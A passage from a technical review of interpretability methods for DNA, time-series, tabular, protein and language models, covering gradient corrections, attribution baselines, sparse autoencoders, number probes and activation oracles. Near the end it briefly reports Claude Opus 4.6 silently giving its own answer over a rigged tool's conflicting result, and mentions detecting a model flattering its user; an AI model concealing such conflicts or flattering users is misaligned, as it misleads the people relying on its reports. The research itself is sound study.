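which describes a flat surface in four-dimensional space. No training example lies off this surface, so the model's output can rise or fall steeply there without causing errors on real sequences. A gradient measures the slope for each of the four numbers separately, so it includes the slope off the surface.

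Majdandzic, Rajesh and Koo (2023), in *Correcting gradient-based interpretations of deep neural networks for genomics*, treat the off-surface part as noise and remove it. The direction perpendicular to the surface is $n = \tfrac12(1,1,1,1)$, so the corrected gradient is

$$G^{\text{corrected}} = G - (G \cdot n)\,n, \qquad \text{or} \qquad G_a^{\text{corrected}} = G_a - \tfrac14 \sum_b G_b$$

In other words, they subtract the mean of the four entries at each position.

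Suppose the gradient for A, C, G and T is (2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0). The mean is 2.0, so the corrected gradient is (0.1, −0.1, 0, 0). If the base present is A, a common attribution score falls from 2.1 to 0.1. The smaller score is more sensible because mutating A to C subtracts 1 from the input's A entry and adds 1 to its C entry, so both versions of the gradient predict a change of only −0.2. Nearly all of the original 2.1 comes from the effect of raising all four entries together, which no mutation can do.

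The corrected gradient is still approximate, because real sequences lie only at the corners of the surface and the model's output may curve between them.

Majdandzic and colleagues tested the correction on 20,000 artificial sequences, each 200 bases long. They had planted motifs, the short patterns that proteins bind to, so they knew which positions mattered. They trained each of four convolutional networks 50 times and compared the attribution maps with the planted motifs on three measures of similarity. Correction consistently made the maps match the motifs more closely.

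The 2023 paper calls the improvement substantial, but shows it in charts rather than summarising it in one number. An earlier version, *Statistical correction of input gradients for black box models trained with categorical input features* (Majdandzic and Koo, 2021), calls it "small, but significant", which fits the geometry better. If a gradient makes an angle $\alpha$ with the surface, the correction can raise its cosine similarity with the true pattern by at most $1 - \cos\alpha$, which is 0.13 at 30° and 0.5 at 60°. In the 2023 experiments, 20% to 40% of positions had angles above 30° and only 5% to 15% had angles above 60°, so most positions had little to gain. The earlier version also found larger angles outside the motifs than inside them. Much of the benefit therefore comes from removing importance wrongly assigned to bases outside the motifs, which helps biologists decide which bases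 to test in the laboratory.

Nobody knows the correct positions in real binding data, so Majdandzic and colleagues used the average map from 50 models as a substitute. This standard somewhat favours the correction, because averaging removes random variation between models and the correction targets one source of that variation. Comparison with the average also would not reveal an error common to all 50 models.

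Another general-purpose method, in silico mutagenesis, needs no correction. It changes one base at a time and records how the prediction changes, so it only gives the model real sequences. The fault in the gradient therefore comes from considering inputs that cannot exist, and general methods that avoid such inputs don't have it. However, in silico mutagenesis requires many predictions. A 200-base sequence requires 600 extra predictions, and some current models read more than 500,000 bases at once, which would require over 1.5 million. Subtracting the mean has since become a common step in research on gene regulation, including with attribution methods other than plain gradients.

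### Reference sequences and checks for DNA

Some attribution methods also need a reference, an input that represents the absence of a signal. Majdandzic and colleagues used all zeros as the reference for one such method, integrated gradients, but four zeros at a position do not encode any base. Genomics researchers often shuffle the original sequence instead, keeping the frequencies of neighbouring pairs of bases. This gives a valid sequence that has a similar composition but usually lacks the motif.

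A software tutorial, tangermeme's *Attribution Trickiness and DeepLiftShap Implementations*, compares a genomics library that does this automatically with Captum, a general-purpose attribution library. Both implement DeepLIFT/SHAP, which divides the difference between two predictions among the input positions. Its scores $A$ should add up to that difference:

$$\sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,(X_{ij} - X^r_{ij}) = f(X) - f(X^r)$$

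where $X$ is the sequence and $X^r$ the reference. A large gap between the two sides indicates a faulty calculation.

On a model that predicts where the protein GATA2 binds, the general library Captum correctly calculated the same attributions as tangermeme for the total amount of binding. Captum's built-in check reported gaps of 2.3 to 3.8, while tangermeme's reported gaps of about $10^{-7}$. Captum's gaps were a false alarm, because it ran the check after an adjustment for the coding of bases, and the equation being checked no longer holds after that adjustment.

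The same tangermeme check revealed an error when the model predicted the shape of binding across 1,000 positions. The gaps were 0.66 to 1.40 because this specialised library, too, had treated a custom nonlinear layer as linear. They fell to about $10^{-7}$ once its developer registered the layer.

Researchers often check an attribution map against known biology by reporting how much it overlaps with a known motif. *Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) points out that a meaningless map also overlaps by chance. Suppose the score is the share of a ten-base motif found among a map's ten top-ranked positions. A random map scores 0.05 on average in a 200-base window and 0.01 in a 1,000-base window. The paper corrects for chance in the same way as Cohen's kappa, so the same raw score of 0.06 becomes 0.01 in the shorter window and 0.05 in the longer one.

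Genetic studies of people raise a different problem, because neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together. *Benchmarking interpretability of deep learning for predictive genomics* therefore adds decoy variants, made by shuffling genotypes between people in whole blocks. Block shuffling keeps the decoys realistic by preserving their frequencies and their links with neighbouring variants, but it removes any connection with the trait, so a good attribution method should rank them low. The study also found that plain gradients varied about three to four times as much as integrated gradients or DeepLIFT across models with different numbers of layers.

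### Time series: the right moment but the wrong measurement

A multivariate time series records several quantities at each step, such as a patient's heart rate, blood pressure and temperature every hour. An explanation has to identify both the right time and the right quantity. In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) tested ten standard attribution methods on artificial series for which they knew both. Each series had 50 quantities over 50 time steps. In most datasets, they added a constant to the values in one region for the first class and subtracted it for the second, so only this region distinguished the classes. They made 70 datasets by varying the region and the background process, and reported results for models more than 95% accurate.

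The methods often found the right time steps but then marked almost every quantity at those steps as important, including quantities that contained only noise. In many cases they did little better than a random ranking. Researchers often test an explanation by deleting the top-ranked inputs, and treat a steep fall in the model's accuracy as a sign that the explanation is good. That test would not have revealed these failures, because the methods that caused the steepest falls mostly had the lowest precision and recall.

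The failure depended on the model and the arrangement of the data, as well as the type of data. When Ismail and colleagues gave the same series to two networks, gradients picked out the right region for a convolutional network of the kind used for images, but not for a temporal convolutional network, which is designed for sequences. Rearranging the data into a single long series also gave clear maps. They do not recommend treating time series as pictures, because this often makes the model less accurate, and they could not explain the failure mathematically. But a tool chosen only to suit time series might still fail on some models that process them.

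Their remedy works with any attribution method $R$ and separates the two questions:

1. Mask all the quantities at one time step, recompute the attributions and add up the changes. This gives the step's score, $\Delta_t^{\text{time}} = \sum |R(X) - R(X_{\setminus t})|$.
2. At each step whose score exceeds a threshold, mask one quantity at a time and score it in the same way.
3. Multiply the two scores.

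The table gives the results for plain gradients on the temporal convolutional network. Each score is the area under a curve, and higher is better.

| | Precision | Recall | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region in a fixed place, plain gradient | 0.328 | 0.457 | 0.331 |
| Region in a fixed place, two steps | 0.381 | 0.471 | 0.399 |
| Region in a varying place, plain gradient | 0.229 | 0.394 | 0.225 |
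| Region in a varying place, two steps | 0.326 | 0.456 | 0.335 |

The gains are real, but the scores remain low. In the standard versions of these datasets, more than 35% of the entries are informative, so marking entries at random would give a precision above 0.35. The scores are areas under curves and can't be compared directly with that figure, but a random baseline would have made them easier to judge. The method also requires a lot of computation. A 50-by-50 series needs 2,551 attribution runs instead of one if every step passes the threshold, and 301 if only five do.

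Masking raises the same problem as the all-zero DNA reference. The method replaces masked values with zero, which is an ordinary value in most of the artificial series but not for a patient's body temperature. A model's response to a body temperature of zero may reveal little about how it handles real patients' data.

*WinTSR* (2024) criticises earlier benchmarks for using simple models and testing mostly classification. It proposes a windowed version of the two-step method and provides software for more than 20 recent models. On electrocardiograms, *Signal or noise?* tested whether an attribution method gives similar maps for models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The average correlation between maps was 0.29 for Guided GradCAM and 0.82 for SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. Low agreement calls for caution, although two models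 may really rely on different parts of a heartbeat. Even when maps agree, this is weak evidence that they are faithful, because smoothing can make maps alike whether or not they are right. Ismail and colleagues found that SmoothGrad was the one method their remedy did not improve.

### Tables: removing a column has two meanings

Tabular foundation models such as TabPFN and TabICL predict one column of a table from the others. Their developers train them in advance on many tables. A user then gives the model a whole training table and the rows to predict, much as someone might put worked examples in a prompt. The model needs no further training, but it has to process the training table whenever it makes predictions.

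This matters for Shapley values, a popular way to divide a prediction among columns. If $F$ is the set of $p$ columns and $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the columns in $S$ are known, the value for column $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

A table with 10 columns has 1,024 possible sets of columns, and one with 20 has more than a million, so software usually samples them. For each set, researchers must also decide what it means for a column to be unknown. They can replace its values with values from other rows, or remove the column and retrain the model.

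Suppose a table of houses lists floor area twice, once in square metres and once in square feet. Shuffling the first column creates houses whose two areas disagree, and the predictions get worse if the model relies on that column. Removing the column and retraining the model barely changes the predictions, since the other column contains the same information. Shuffling can therefore show that a particular model relies on a column even when retraining shows that the column isn't needed. Shuffling also has the same weakness as the DNA gradients, because it tests the model on combinations that never occur.

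The article *The interpretability tax on tabular foundation models* shows that interpretability methods can take much longer to run on these models than on older ones. Permutation importance, for example, shuffles one column at a time and records how much accuracy falls. With five columns and five shuffles of each, it takes 26 rounds of predictions. On a laptop, this took 104 seconds for TabICL with 700 training rows and 300 test rows, much longer than a random forest, an older kind of table model, would need.

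One adaptation sends all the shuffled copies to the model together, so the model processes the training table only once. As a rough illustration, suppose the model compares every training row with every other and every test row with every training row. Then 26 separate calls require about 18.2 million comparisons, while one combined call requires about 6 million. Combining the calls saves time without changing the explanation, provided the computer has enough memory.

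The other adaptation, removing a column and retraining, does change the explanation. For the random forest, this took about ten times as long as shuffling. For TabICL, it took about the same time, because retraining only means giving the model a smaller table. The retraining version of Shapley values becomes more attractive for the same reason. A researcher who switches to retraining may answer questions about the data better but no longer answer questions about the model. This distinction is less sharp for tabular foundation models, since their weights stay the same and only the input table changes, but shuffling and retraining will still give different results for the duplicated floor area.

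### Proteins and genomes: the same autoencoder with different labels

Researchers have applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to biology with few changes. Protein language models learn from sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins. In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on one such model, ESM-2. Up to 2,548 SAE latents per layer matched known biological annotations, covering up to 143 concepts such as binding sites and structural motifs. By comparison, at most 46 of the model's own neurons per layer matched, covering up to 15 concepts.

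Those counts overstate the SAE's advantage over neurons, because each SAE had about 10,000 latents and each layer only 320 neurons. About 25% of the latents matched an annotation, compared with about 14% of the neurons. The range of concepts matched is better evidence for the SAE, although having more latents also gives it more chances to match a rare concept.

Judging the latents did require specialised methods. Few people can look at a stretch of amino acids and say what it does, so Simon and Zou compared the latents with annotations from Swiss-Prot, a database curated by experts. They also adapted the score, measuring precision on individual amino acids but counting an annotated region as found if the latent fired anywhere within it, since a latent may respond only to the most distinctive part of a region.

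Adams and colleagues (2025), who introduced the InterProt viewer in their study of ESM-2, found that some latents were general and others responded to particular protein families. They trained linear probes on the latents to predict properties such as stability at high temperatures, and recovered sequence patterns that biologists already associated with those properties. SAEs trained on Evo 2, a model of DNA from across the tree of life, produced latents for the boundaries between coding and non-coding parts of genes, and for viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. In these examples a general-purpose tool found biological structure, but they do not show what share of the latents is meaningful.

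Matching latents to a database of annotations can only confirm what biologists have already recorded. A latent without a match could be a discovery, a mixture of several features or noise, and the annotations don't show which. Laboratory experiments could, but they cost far more than asking a language model to describe a latent that fires on English text.

### Autoencoders for forecasting models

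Researchers have only recently applied SAEs to time-series models. According to *Dissecting Chronos* (2026), its study of the forecasting model Chronos was the first to apply one to a time-series foundation model. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) extends the approach to clinical models. This work raises the question of whether the SAE itself should change.

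Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, argue that it should. Their autoencoder works on models that cut each variable's history into short patches. It has one dictionary for patterns that occur in many variables and a small private dictionary for each variable $c$:

$$\hat{h} = D^{\text{sh}} z^{\text{sh}} + D^{\text{priv}}_c z^{\text{priv}} + b$$

A further penalty discourages latents from switching on and off between neighbouring patches $p$ and $p+1$:

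$$L_{\text{temp}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,w_p\,\lVert z_{p+1} - z_p \rVert_1\,\big]$$

The weight $w_p$ is close to 1 when the raw data in the two patches look alike and close to 0 when they differ, so the latents can still change at a sudden spike. Liu and Xie also use an existing design that computes separately whether a latent fires and how strongly. In the final stage, they tune the autoencoder so that its reconstructions preserve the model's forecasts.

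They compared it with four ordinary SAEs on the forecasting model PatchTST, using three datasets from electricity transformers and one of weather measurements. The table shows how much the forecast changes when reconstructions replace the activations, and how strongly latents correlate with simple patterns in the data, such as slope and volatility. "Best other" is the best of the four ordinary SAEs on each measure.

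| | Forecast error (×1,000), TSAE | Best other | Correlation with patterns, TSAE | Best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 5.10 | 5.33 | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| ETTh2 | 2.70 | 3.66 | 0.57 | 0.75 |
| ETTm1 | 5.00 | 5.50 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| Weather | 2.52 | 2.84 | 0.31 | 0.32 |

TSAE preserved forecasts best on all four datasets, but its latents never had the highest correlation with recognisable patterns. Picking the best of four gives the ordinary SAEs an advantage, and some of the gaps are small compared with the variation between runs. Still, the results provide no evidence that the specialised design makes individual latents easier to interpret, and Liu and Xie say that meaning must be checked separately even when reconstruction improves.

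Even TSAE's advantage on forecasts is hard to attribute to the structure of time series. Only TSAE had the final tuning stage, which trains directly on a measure of forecast error, and its private dictionaries give it extra capacity. Liu and Xie tested removing the private dictionaries, the separate firing decision and the time penalty individually, but not the tuning. The time penalty, the part designed for the order of time, did little to reduce how often latents switched. Removing it raised the switching rate by only about 6%, while removing the private dictionaries raised it by 39% to 69%.

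The advantage also depended on the model. TSAE preserved forecasts best on iTransformer, which has one token per variable, so the time penalty cannot apply. On DLinear, a simpler forecasting model, two ordinary SAEs did better, with errors of 6.88 and 7.02 compared with 7.91 for TSAE.

Liu and Xie also tested whether deleting selected latents changed the forecasts. In the shared dictionary, deleting latents that tracked a visible pattern changed the forecasts 2.0 to 2.4 times as much as deleting control latents that fired about as often. For private latents, the ratio was 3.0 on one dataset but only 1.1 and 1.3 on the other two. Some of the latents therefore affect the forecasts, but the experiment used selected examples and did not compare TSAE with an ordinary SAE.

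### Which part of the tool had to change

| Data and method | What researchers changed | Part of the tool |
|---|---|---|
| DNA, gradients | Subtracted the mean at each position | Input geometry |
| DNA, DeepLIFT/SHAP | Used shuffled sequences as references and moved the sum check | Baseline and means of checking |
| Time series, attribution | Scored time steps before individual quantities | Unit of analysis |
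| Tables, column importance | Removed columns instead of shuffling them | Baseline |
| Proteins, SAEs | Took labels from biological databases and scored whole regions | Means of checking |
| Forecasting models, SAEs | Added a dictionary for each variable and a penalty on switching | Unit of analysis |

In the first five cases, researchers kept the general-purpose method and changed its inputs, its reference or how they judged the results. Only the forecasting autoencoder builds the structure of the data into what the tool learns, as a sinusoidal probe does for numbers. It is also the case where ordinary versions came closest to matching the specialised one.

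## What a specialised method needs, and how far to specialise

A specialised method needs evidence that a model's activations follow the encoding the method assumes, and that assuming this encoding works better than using a general-purpose tool with the same data and labels. Few of the studies so far provide both, and their gaps suggest seven requirements.

### Seven requirements

1. State the encoding and its rivals before testing. "Numbers lie on circles of period 2, 5 and 10" can turn out to be false, while "numbers have some structure" hardly can. Barez and colleagues describe recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible. Rivals matter because a wrong encoding can still beat chance if it resembles the right one.
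2. Train a general reader on the same activations and labels. Otherwise any advantage may come from the labels, as it may have when the sinusoidal probe beat the tuned lens on long numbers.
3. Test on values that were absent from training. A probe can memorise the values it has seen, so only new values show whether the assumed rule holds.
4. Repeat the procedure with the values in a shuffled order. If the probe still succeeds, its success doesn't depend on the order that the encoding assumes.
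5. Use realistic text. A probe trained on one fixed sentence may rely on features of that sentence.
6. Change the value inside the model and check the output, using a simple map chosen in advance. With an unrestricted map, a successful intervention is compatible with any algorithm.
7. Decide beforehand what would show that the assumption has failed. A specialised probe returns an answer for every activation, including those it doesn't suit.

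Researchers can get a failure sign cheaply by running a plain classifier, with no assumption about structure, next to the specialised probe. Suppose the model does the task well, so the value must be available somewhere. The four possible results then have different explanations:

| Plain classifier, on values it has seen | Specialised probe, on unseen values | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | The activations follow the assumed encoding or a similar one |
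| High | Low | The value is present, but the encoding doesn't predict where new values lie |
| Low | High | The classifier had too few examples of each value |
| Low | Low | The value is at another token or layer, or in a form that neither reader can express |

The number embeddings of OLMo 2 32B, which adds almost without error, belong in the second row.

### Natural text and templates

Štefánik and colleagues trained two sets of probes on Llama 3.2 1B, one using numbers in natural text and the other using numbers in synthetic arithmetic templates, then tested each set on both kinds of text. All the probes did well on the kind of text they were trained on, but only the natural-text probes also worked on the other kind.

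A simple model of an activation suggests why. Suppose the activation is the sum of a part $s(n)$ that depends on the number and a part $c$ that depends on the rest of the text. The probe's first step then gives

$$W_{\text{in}} h = W_{\text{in}}\, s(n) + W_{\text{in}}\, c$$

In a template, $c$ hardly varies, so training can correct for it as a constant without making $W_{\text{in}}$ ignore it. In natural text, $c$ changes from sentence to sentence, so the same weights add noise to every reading. If this explanation is right, the probe causes the failure, and the model may encode numbers the same way in both settings.

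The "natural text" collection has about 700,000 passages, including recipes, medical codes and legal timelines, but about 84% of it comes from three sets of mathematical and numerical-reasoning questions. If the researchers sampled in proportion to size, the natural-text probes were trained on many numbers in sums, which would make their transfer to templates less surprising. The failure of template-trained probes on natural text is the more useful result, because so much research on arithmetic inside models uses only templates.

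### Weekdays and months, with one left out

The same researchers tested their parametric sinusoidal probe on weekdays and months, leaving each value out of training in turn and testing the probe on it. In all six models, the probe read 6 of the 7 days and 11 of the 12 months correctly. The older sinusoidal probe read 3 to 7 days and 5 to 10 months. The parametric probe did less well on the words "one" to "ten", mostly reading 5 to 8 of them correctly, but it still did better than the older probe.

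These are each probe's best validation scores. Because there are so few values, choosing settings on the same values used for scoring can raise the scores noticeably.

The parametric probe always missed the first item, Monday or January. When the researchers reversed the lists, it missed Sunday and December instead. The error therefore depends on an item's position, not on which day or month it is, which suggests a fault in the probe. The older probe read all seven days in one model, including Monday, which supports this. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the formula fails at the value zero. At $n = 0$, each wave $a_k \sin(\phi_k + f_k n)$ reduces to $a_k \sin\phi_k$, so its frequency has no effect. Numbering the days from 1 to 7 would test this. The probe would then read Monday correctly if the value zero is the cause, but would still miss it if the cause is the first position.

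With only seven days, researchers could run the leave-one-out test on every possible order as a shuffled control. Ignoring rotations and reflections, there are $6!/2 = 360$ ways to arrange the days around a circle. The true order should score near the top, but not necessarily first, because a probe with an adjustable frequency also fits the orders made by taking every second or every third day. If the model spaces the days evenly, these three arrangements should do equally well and the other 357 worse. That result would also rule out a shortcut in which the probe picks the missing day because the activation matches none of the six it was trained on.

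### An illustration: calendar dates

Calendar dates are a good case for applying all seven requirements because they combine several structures. The following design is an illustration, not a published experiment.

Suppose researchers want to know how a model represents "14 March 2023" at the last token of the date. They could begin with four candidate encodings: a circle of seven weekdays, a circle of twelve months, a line for the year, and a string of separate digits, as in 20230314. A model may use several at once. Researchers can distinguish the encodings by comparing pairs of dates, because each encoding places different pairs close together.

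| Pair of dates | Weekday circle | Month circle | Year line | Digit string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2023 and 1 January 2024 | 1 step | 1 step | 1 year | 4 digits differ |
| 14 March 2023 and 14 November 2023 | Same | 4 steps | Same | 2 digits differ |
| 14 March 2023 and 14 March 2024 | 2 steps | Same | 1 year | 1 digit differs |
| 14 March 2023 and 21 March 2023 | Same | Same | Same | 2 digits differ |

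The last row shows that the weekday, month and year together don't identify a date, since every weekday occurs four or five times in a month. If the model can repeat the date exactly, it must also store the day of the month, perhaps as digits. The month circle could also be a continuous circle covering the whole year, instead of twelve separate points. The continuous circle places 31 January next to 1 February, whereas the twelve-point circle places 31 January at the same point as 1 January.

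The researchers would train on dates in news reports, letters and legal documents, in several formats, with the weekday removed from the text. They would give a plain classifier the same activations and labels. They would hold out some months completely, and a wider gap would separate a circle from simple interpolation much more clearly. If they leave out only July, a probe with no circle could estimate July's position by averaging June and August. On an even circle, that average points in the right direction and is 87% as long as the true July vector. If they leave out June, July and August, the nearest months are May and September, and their average is only 50% as long.

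The weekday needs different care because it isn't in the text. If a probe reads Tuesday from "14 March 2023", either the model or the probe has computed it. A linear probe can add stored numbers, but it can't get the right weekday for every date from a separately stored day, month and year, because the calculation wraps round at seven. If a linear probe read the weekday of new dates accurately, that would therefore be fairly good evidence that the model had computed it.

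To test whether the model uses the month circle, the researchers would move the activation from March to July and leave the rest alone:

$$h' = h + C\,\big[B(7) - B(3)\big]^\top, \qquad B(m) = \Big[\cos\tfrac{2\pi m}{12},\ \sin\tfrac{2\pi m}{12}\Big]$$

The matrix $C$ comes from a regression on real dates. After the swap, the model should answer July when asked for the month and still answer 14 when asked for the day of the month. A swap counts as a success only if both answers are right. The test should use days 1 to 28, so that the new date always exists.

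The weekday gives a further check. 14 March 2023 was a Tuesday and 14 July 2023 was a Friday. When March is swapped for July, the model's answer should change to Friday if it computes the weekday after the swap, but stay at Tuesday if it had already computed the weekday. Swapping March for November should leave the answer unchanged in either case, because 14 November 2023 was also a Tuesday.

For comparison, the researchers would copy in the activation from a real date in July, and separately add the difference between the average July and March activations. The second method doesn't assume a circle, but it needs examples from July. The circle would have an advantage over the averages if it worked equally well for months that were missing when $C$ was fitted. If the answer didn't change, the result would be harder to interpret, because later layers can still attend to the word "March".

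### A tool for each data type

The best argument for building a tool for each data type is that general-purpose tools can be wrong in the same direction every time. If a lens recovers 50% of the number tokens that a probe recovers almost perfectly, collecting more examples makes the lens's estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. Comparing models doesn't help either if the lens underestimates all of them.

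The main objection to specialised methods is the effort they take, but it weakens if different models encode a data type in similar ways. Štefánik and colleagues compared the number embeddings of eight models by checking whether numbers that are similar in one model are also similar in another. In every pair of models, these similarities matched more closely for numbers than for a random sample of 1,000 other tokens, although some Phi models matched the others less well. The models also had the same 63 strongest Fourier frequencies, though the match is perfect partly because the researchers chose 63 as the largest number for which all the models had the same set. Even so, the same probe design should suit many models, although the probe must still be trained separately for each one.

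Training such a probe takes little compute. For a model with activations of about 2,000 entries, a probe with 100 waves has roughly 200,000 weights to fit. Most of the work is choosing the encoding, collecting labelled text and running the controls, which researchers have to repeat for every data type.

People using specialised tools also have to know where to apply each one. A sinusoidal probe still returns a number when applied to the token "apples". Someone checking a long document for an unknown problem doesn't know in advance which activations contain dates, quantities or something for which no tool exists. Results are also hard to compare across data types, though publishing the plain classifier's score next to each specialised score would give readers a common reference.

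### One tool that chooses among shapes

A compromise is a single tool with a list of possible encodings. It fits each of them to the training values, compares them on a second set of values, and tests only the winner on a third. If $L_{\text{select}}(f_s)$ is the error of shape $s$ on the second set, the tool chooses

$$\hat{s} = \arg\min_{s \in S} L_{\text{select}}(f_s)$$

Existing research provides much of the list $S$. Kadlčík and colleagues describe earlier proposals that models encode numbers as helices, Fourier waves or logarithms. Researchers could add a straight line, a circle and an unstructured lookup table. Because the procedure is the same for every data type, the results are easier to compare, and no one has to decide beforehand that weekdays are cyclic.

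The third set of values is necessary because a longer list of candidate shapes gives more chances of a lucky result. If each of five wrong shapes had an independent 10% chance of passing a test, at least one would pass 41% of the time. Seven weekdays are hard to split into three sets, since setting aside one day for selection and one for testing leaves five for training. Researchers could instead choose the shape using months and test it on weekdays.

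The tool can't find a shape that isn't on its list, but it can show that none of the listed shapes works. For OLMo 2 32B, that result would have been more informative than a low score from one probe. Picking only the best-scoring shape can also mislead when a model uses several encodings at once, so researchers should report the scores of all the shapes.

### Finding the shape first

In unsupervised discovery, researchers first search the activations for structure without labels, usually by grouping the latents of a sparse autoencoder, and only then work out which shape fits. This is the strongest approach for unknown data types because researchers can find quantities they hadn't thought to look for. The same autoencoder also works for every data type, although training it takes far more data than training a probe.

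Bhalla and colleagues argue that interpretability should treat whole geometric objects, such as circles and curved surfaces, as its basic units. They think this view would explain some known problems with sparse autoencoders. Dictionaries from different training runs may disagree because there are many equally good ways to divide a circle among latents. Steering with one latent may work badly because it pushes the activation off the curve.

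They also steered Llama 3.1 8B by moving activations from the average for one value of a concept to the average for another, for example from Wednesday to Thursday. The probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly along the way, which shows that the region between the two days affects the output. But the model may never produce activations there without steering, and Gupta and colleagues found that real weekday activations leave the gaps between days empty. A smooth response to steering is therefore compatible with seven separate states, so the fitting stage should compare a continuous circle with seven points rather than assume the shape a plot suggests.

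Fitting a shape to the same data used to find it has the same problem as testing a probe on its training values, so researchers need new text for the second stage, and preferably new values. The first stage can also miss shapes, because grouping latents is unreliable when they respond to several things. A tool applied only to the shapes found in the first stage can't recover the missed ones.

### Models that describe activations in words

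Language models trained to describe activations, such as activation oracles, are the most general tools because they need no list of data types or shapes. Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracle on about a million examples, which took 10 hours on one H100 chip for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours on the newer H200 for a 70-billion-parameter one. After training, anyone can ask it about any activation. Adding more kinds of training task improved the results in most of their tests, which is a reason to expect further progress without specialised designs. However, they report that the oracle often guesses wrongly and was not trained to express uncertainty.

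The evidence on exact numbers is so far mostly negative. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, gave Qwen3 32B arithmetic problems and asked an activation oracle to predict the answer before the model wrote it. The oracle kept repeating the same few numbers, with "10" and "12" appearing for every problem, whether the true answer was 138 or −8369.

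The oracle may still have had access to the answer. The researchers note that the correct number might have been high on its list of possible answers, which they didn't test rigorously. Alternatively, Qwen may not have computed the answer at that point, which only a number probe on the same activations could rule out. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to take the first possibility seriously. On yes-or-no questions about whether a model was flattering its user, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, which is chance, because it usually answered "No". But how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No" separated flattering from non-flattering cases well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.83 (0.5 is chance). The same approach could work for numbers if researchers ranked candidate answers by the probabilities the oracle gives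 them.

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, on people's ages, in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*. They used 250 one-sentence summaries of patient notes, each with a name, an age and a medical complaint, and took a single activation from Llama 3.1 8B at the end of each sentence. They tested three tools that answer questions directly from an activation: an activation oracle and two related designs, LatentQA and UAV. Their own tool, AVPO, first generates a reconstruction of the sentence, and a separate model then answers questions from that reconstruction.

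| Source of the answer (%) | Age within two years | Correct name | Invented name |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| UAV | 32 | 8 | 87 |
| Activation oracle | 33 | 1 | 99 |
| LatentQA | 39 | 9 | 90 |
| AVPO, before preference training | 49 | 0 | 6 |
| AVPO, after four rounds | 27 | 3 | 10 |
| Original sentence | 100 | 100 | 0 |

All the tools beat guessing on age, but none came close to reading it reliably, even when answers within two years counted as correct. The activation may not contain all the information, since the model doesn't have to copy a patient's age to the end of the sentence. But AVPO scored 49% before preference training, so the activation held more information than the other tools recovered, at least at the layer AVPO used.

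A tool can get better at describing what a text is about while getting worse at reading exact values. Preference training teaches AVPO to favour reconstructions that support correct answers about a text's main point and details. Over four rounds, it raised AVPO's average score on ordinary texts from 46% to 61%, but accuracy on patients' ages fell from 49% to 27%, even though part of the reward was for keeping names and numbers. A separate experiment on a smaller model measured how closely the names and numbers in a reconstruction matched those in the source, on a scale from 0 to 1. Rewarding only the main point lowered the match from 0.23 to 0.20, and rewarding only names and numbers raised it to just 0.24.

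Natural language autoencoders, a newer design, need no question-and-answer data. One model describes an activation in words, a second rebuilds the activation from the description, and training rewards accurate reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) found that the descriptions' claims about a text's themes were more often correct than their claims about specific details. True claims were also more likely than false ones to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

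Reconstruction is a weak incentive for getting a number right. If the last digit of a number accounts for 2% of the variance in an activation, a description that leaves it out loses only 0.02 of the possible score. By comparison, the autoencoders in the study explain 60% to 80% of the variance overall.

One encouraging case involves an exact number. Claude Opus 4.6 received a sum with the answer 491 and a calculation tool that researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. Descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool, and a separate method, based on sparse autoencoders, found a feature for "ends with 91" active while the model read the problem. This is good evidence for that case, but one selected example can't show how often such descriptions are right. A stronger test would change the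 number in a description, rebuild the activation from it and check whether the model's answer changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with words in a poem, replacing a planned rhyme on "rabbit" with one on "mouse", and it worked about half the time.

A further problem with tools that produce fluent English is that they can answer without using the activations. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, taught a model shuffled facts about fictional people and asked a trained describer about its activations. When asked for a person's country, the describer gave the original, unshuffled answer 94% of the time, presumably by guessing from the name. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, a later conference version of the study by Jakkli and colleagues, recommends removing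 the activations as a standard check, because answers that stay just as good without them must come from somewhere else.

Another control keeps the tokens the same and changes the earlier text. Jakkli and colleagues collected 54 neutral phrases that a model had written both for complete problems and for problems missing a piece of information. The oracle classified both versions the same way in 53 cases. For numbers, researchers could put the phrase "the total is therefore" after sums with different answers.

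The oracle invented details less often after Bauer and colleagues improved its training data and gave it activations from several layers at once. They also recommend asking the same question ten times and keeping an answer only when most of the ten agree. On a task about secret words, this raised accuracy from 47% to 94%, but kept only 19% of the cases. It would not help with a fixed bias, because an oracle that outputs "12" for every sum would give ten answers that match.

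They also trained oracles on narrow tasks and found that these regularly matched linear probes but never clearly beat them. The tasks concerned a model's reasoning, so the result may not apply to reading exact values. It suggests that an oracle needs specialised labels to match a specialised probe, which removes part of the oracle's advantage. An oracle's failure to answer also isn't evidence that the activation lacks the information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026), which studies oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words.

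Oracles may be more useful for deciding which specialised tool to apply. They handle subject matter better than exact values, and recognising that an activation concerns a date or a price depends on subject matter. After four rounds of training, AVPO identified the intent of harmful requests 77% of the time but read ages poorly. An oracle could flag a likely date, and a probe built for dates could then read it.

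### Data type or shape of encoding

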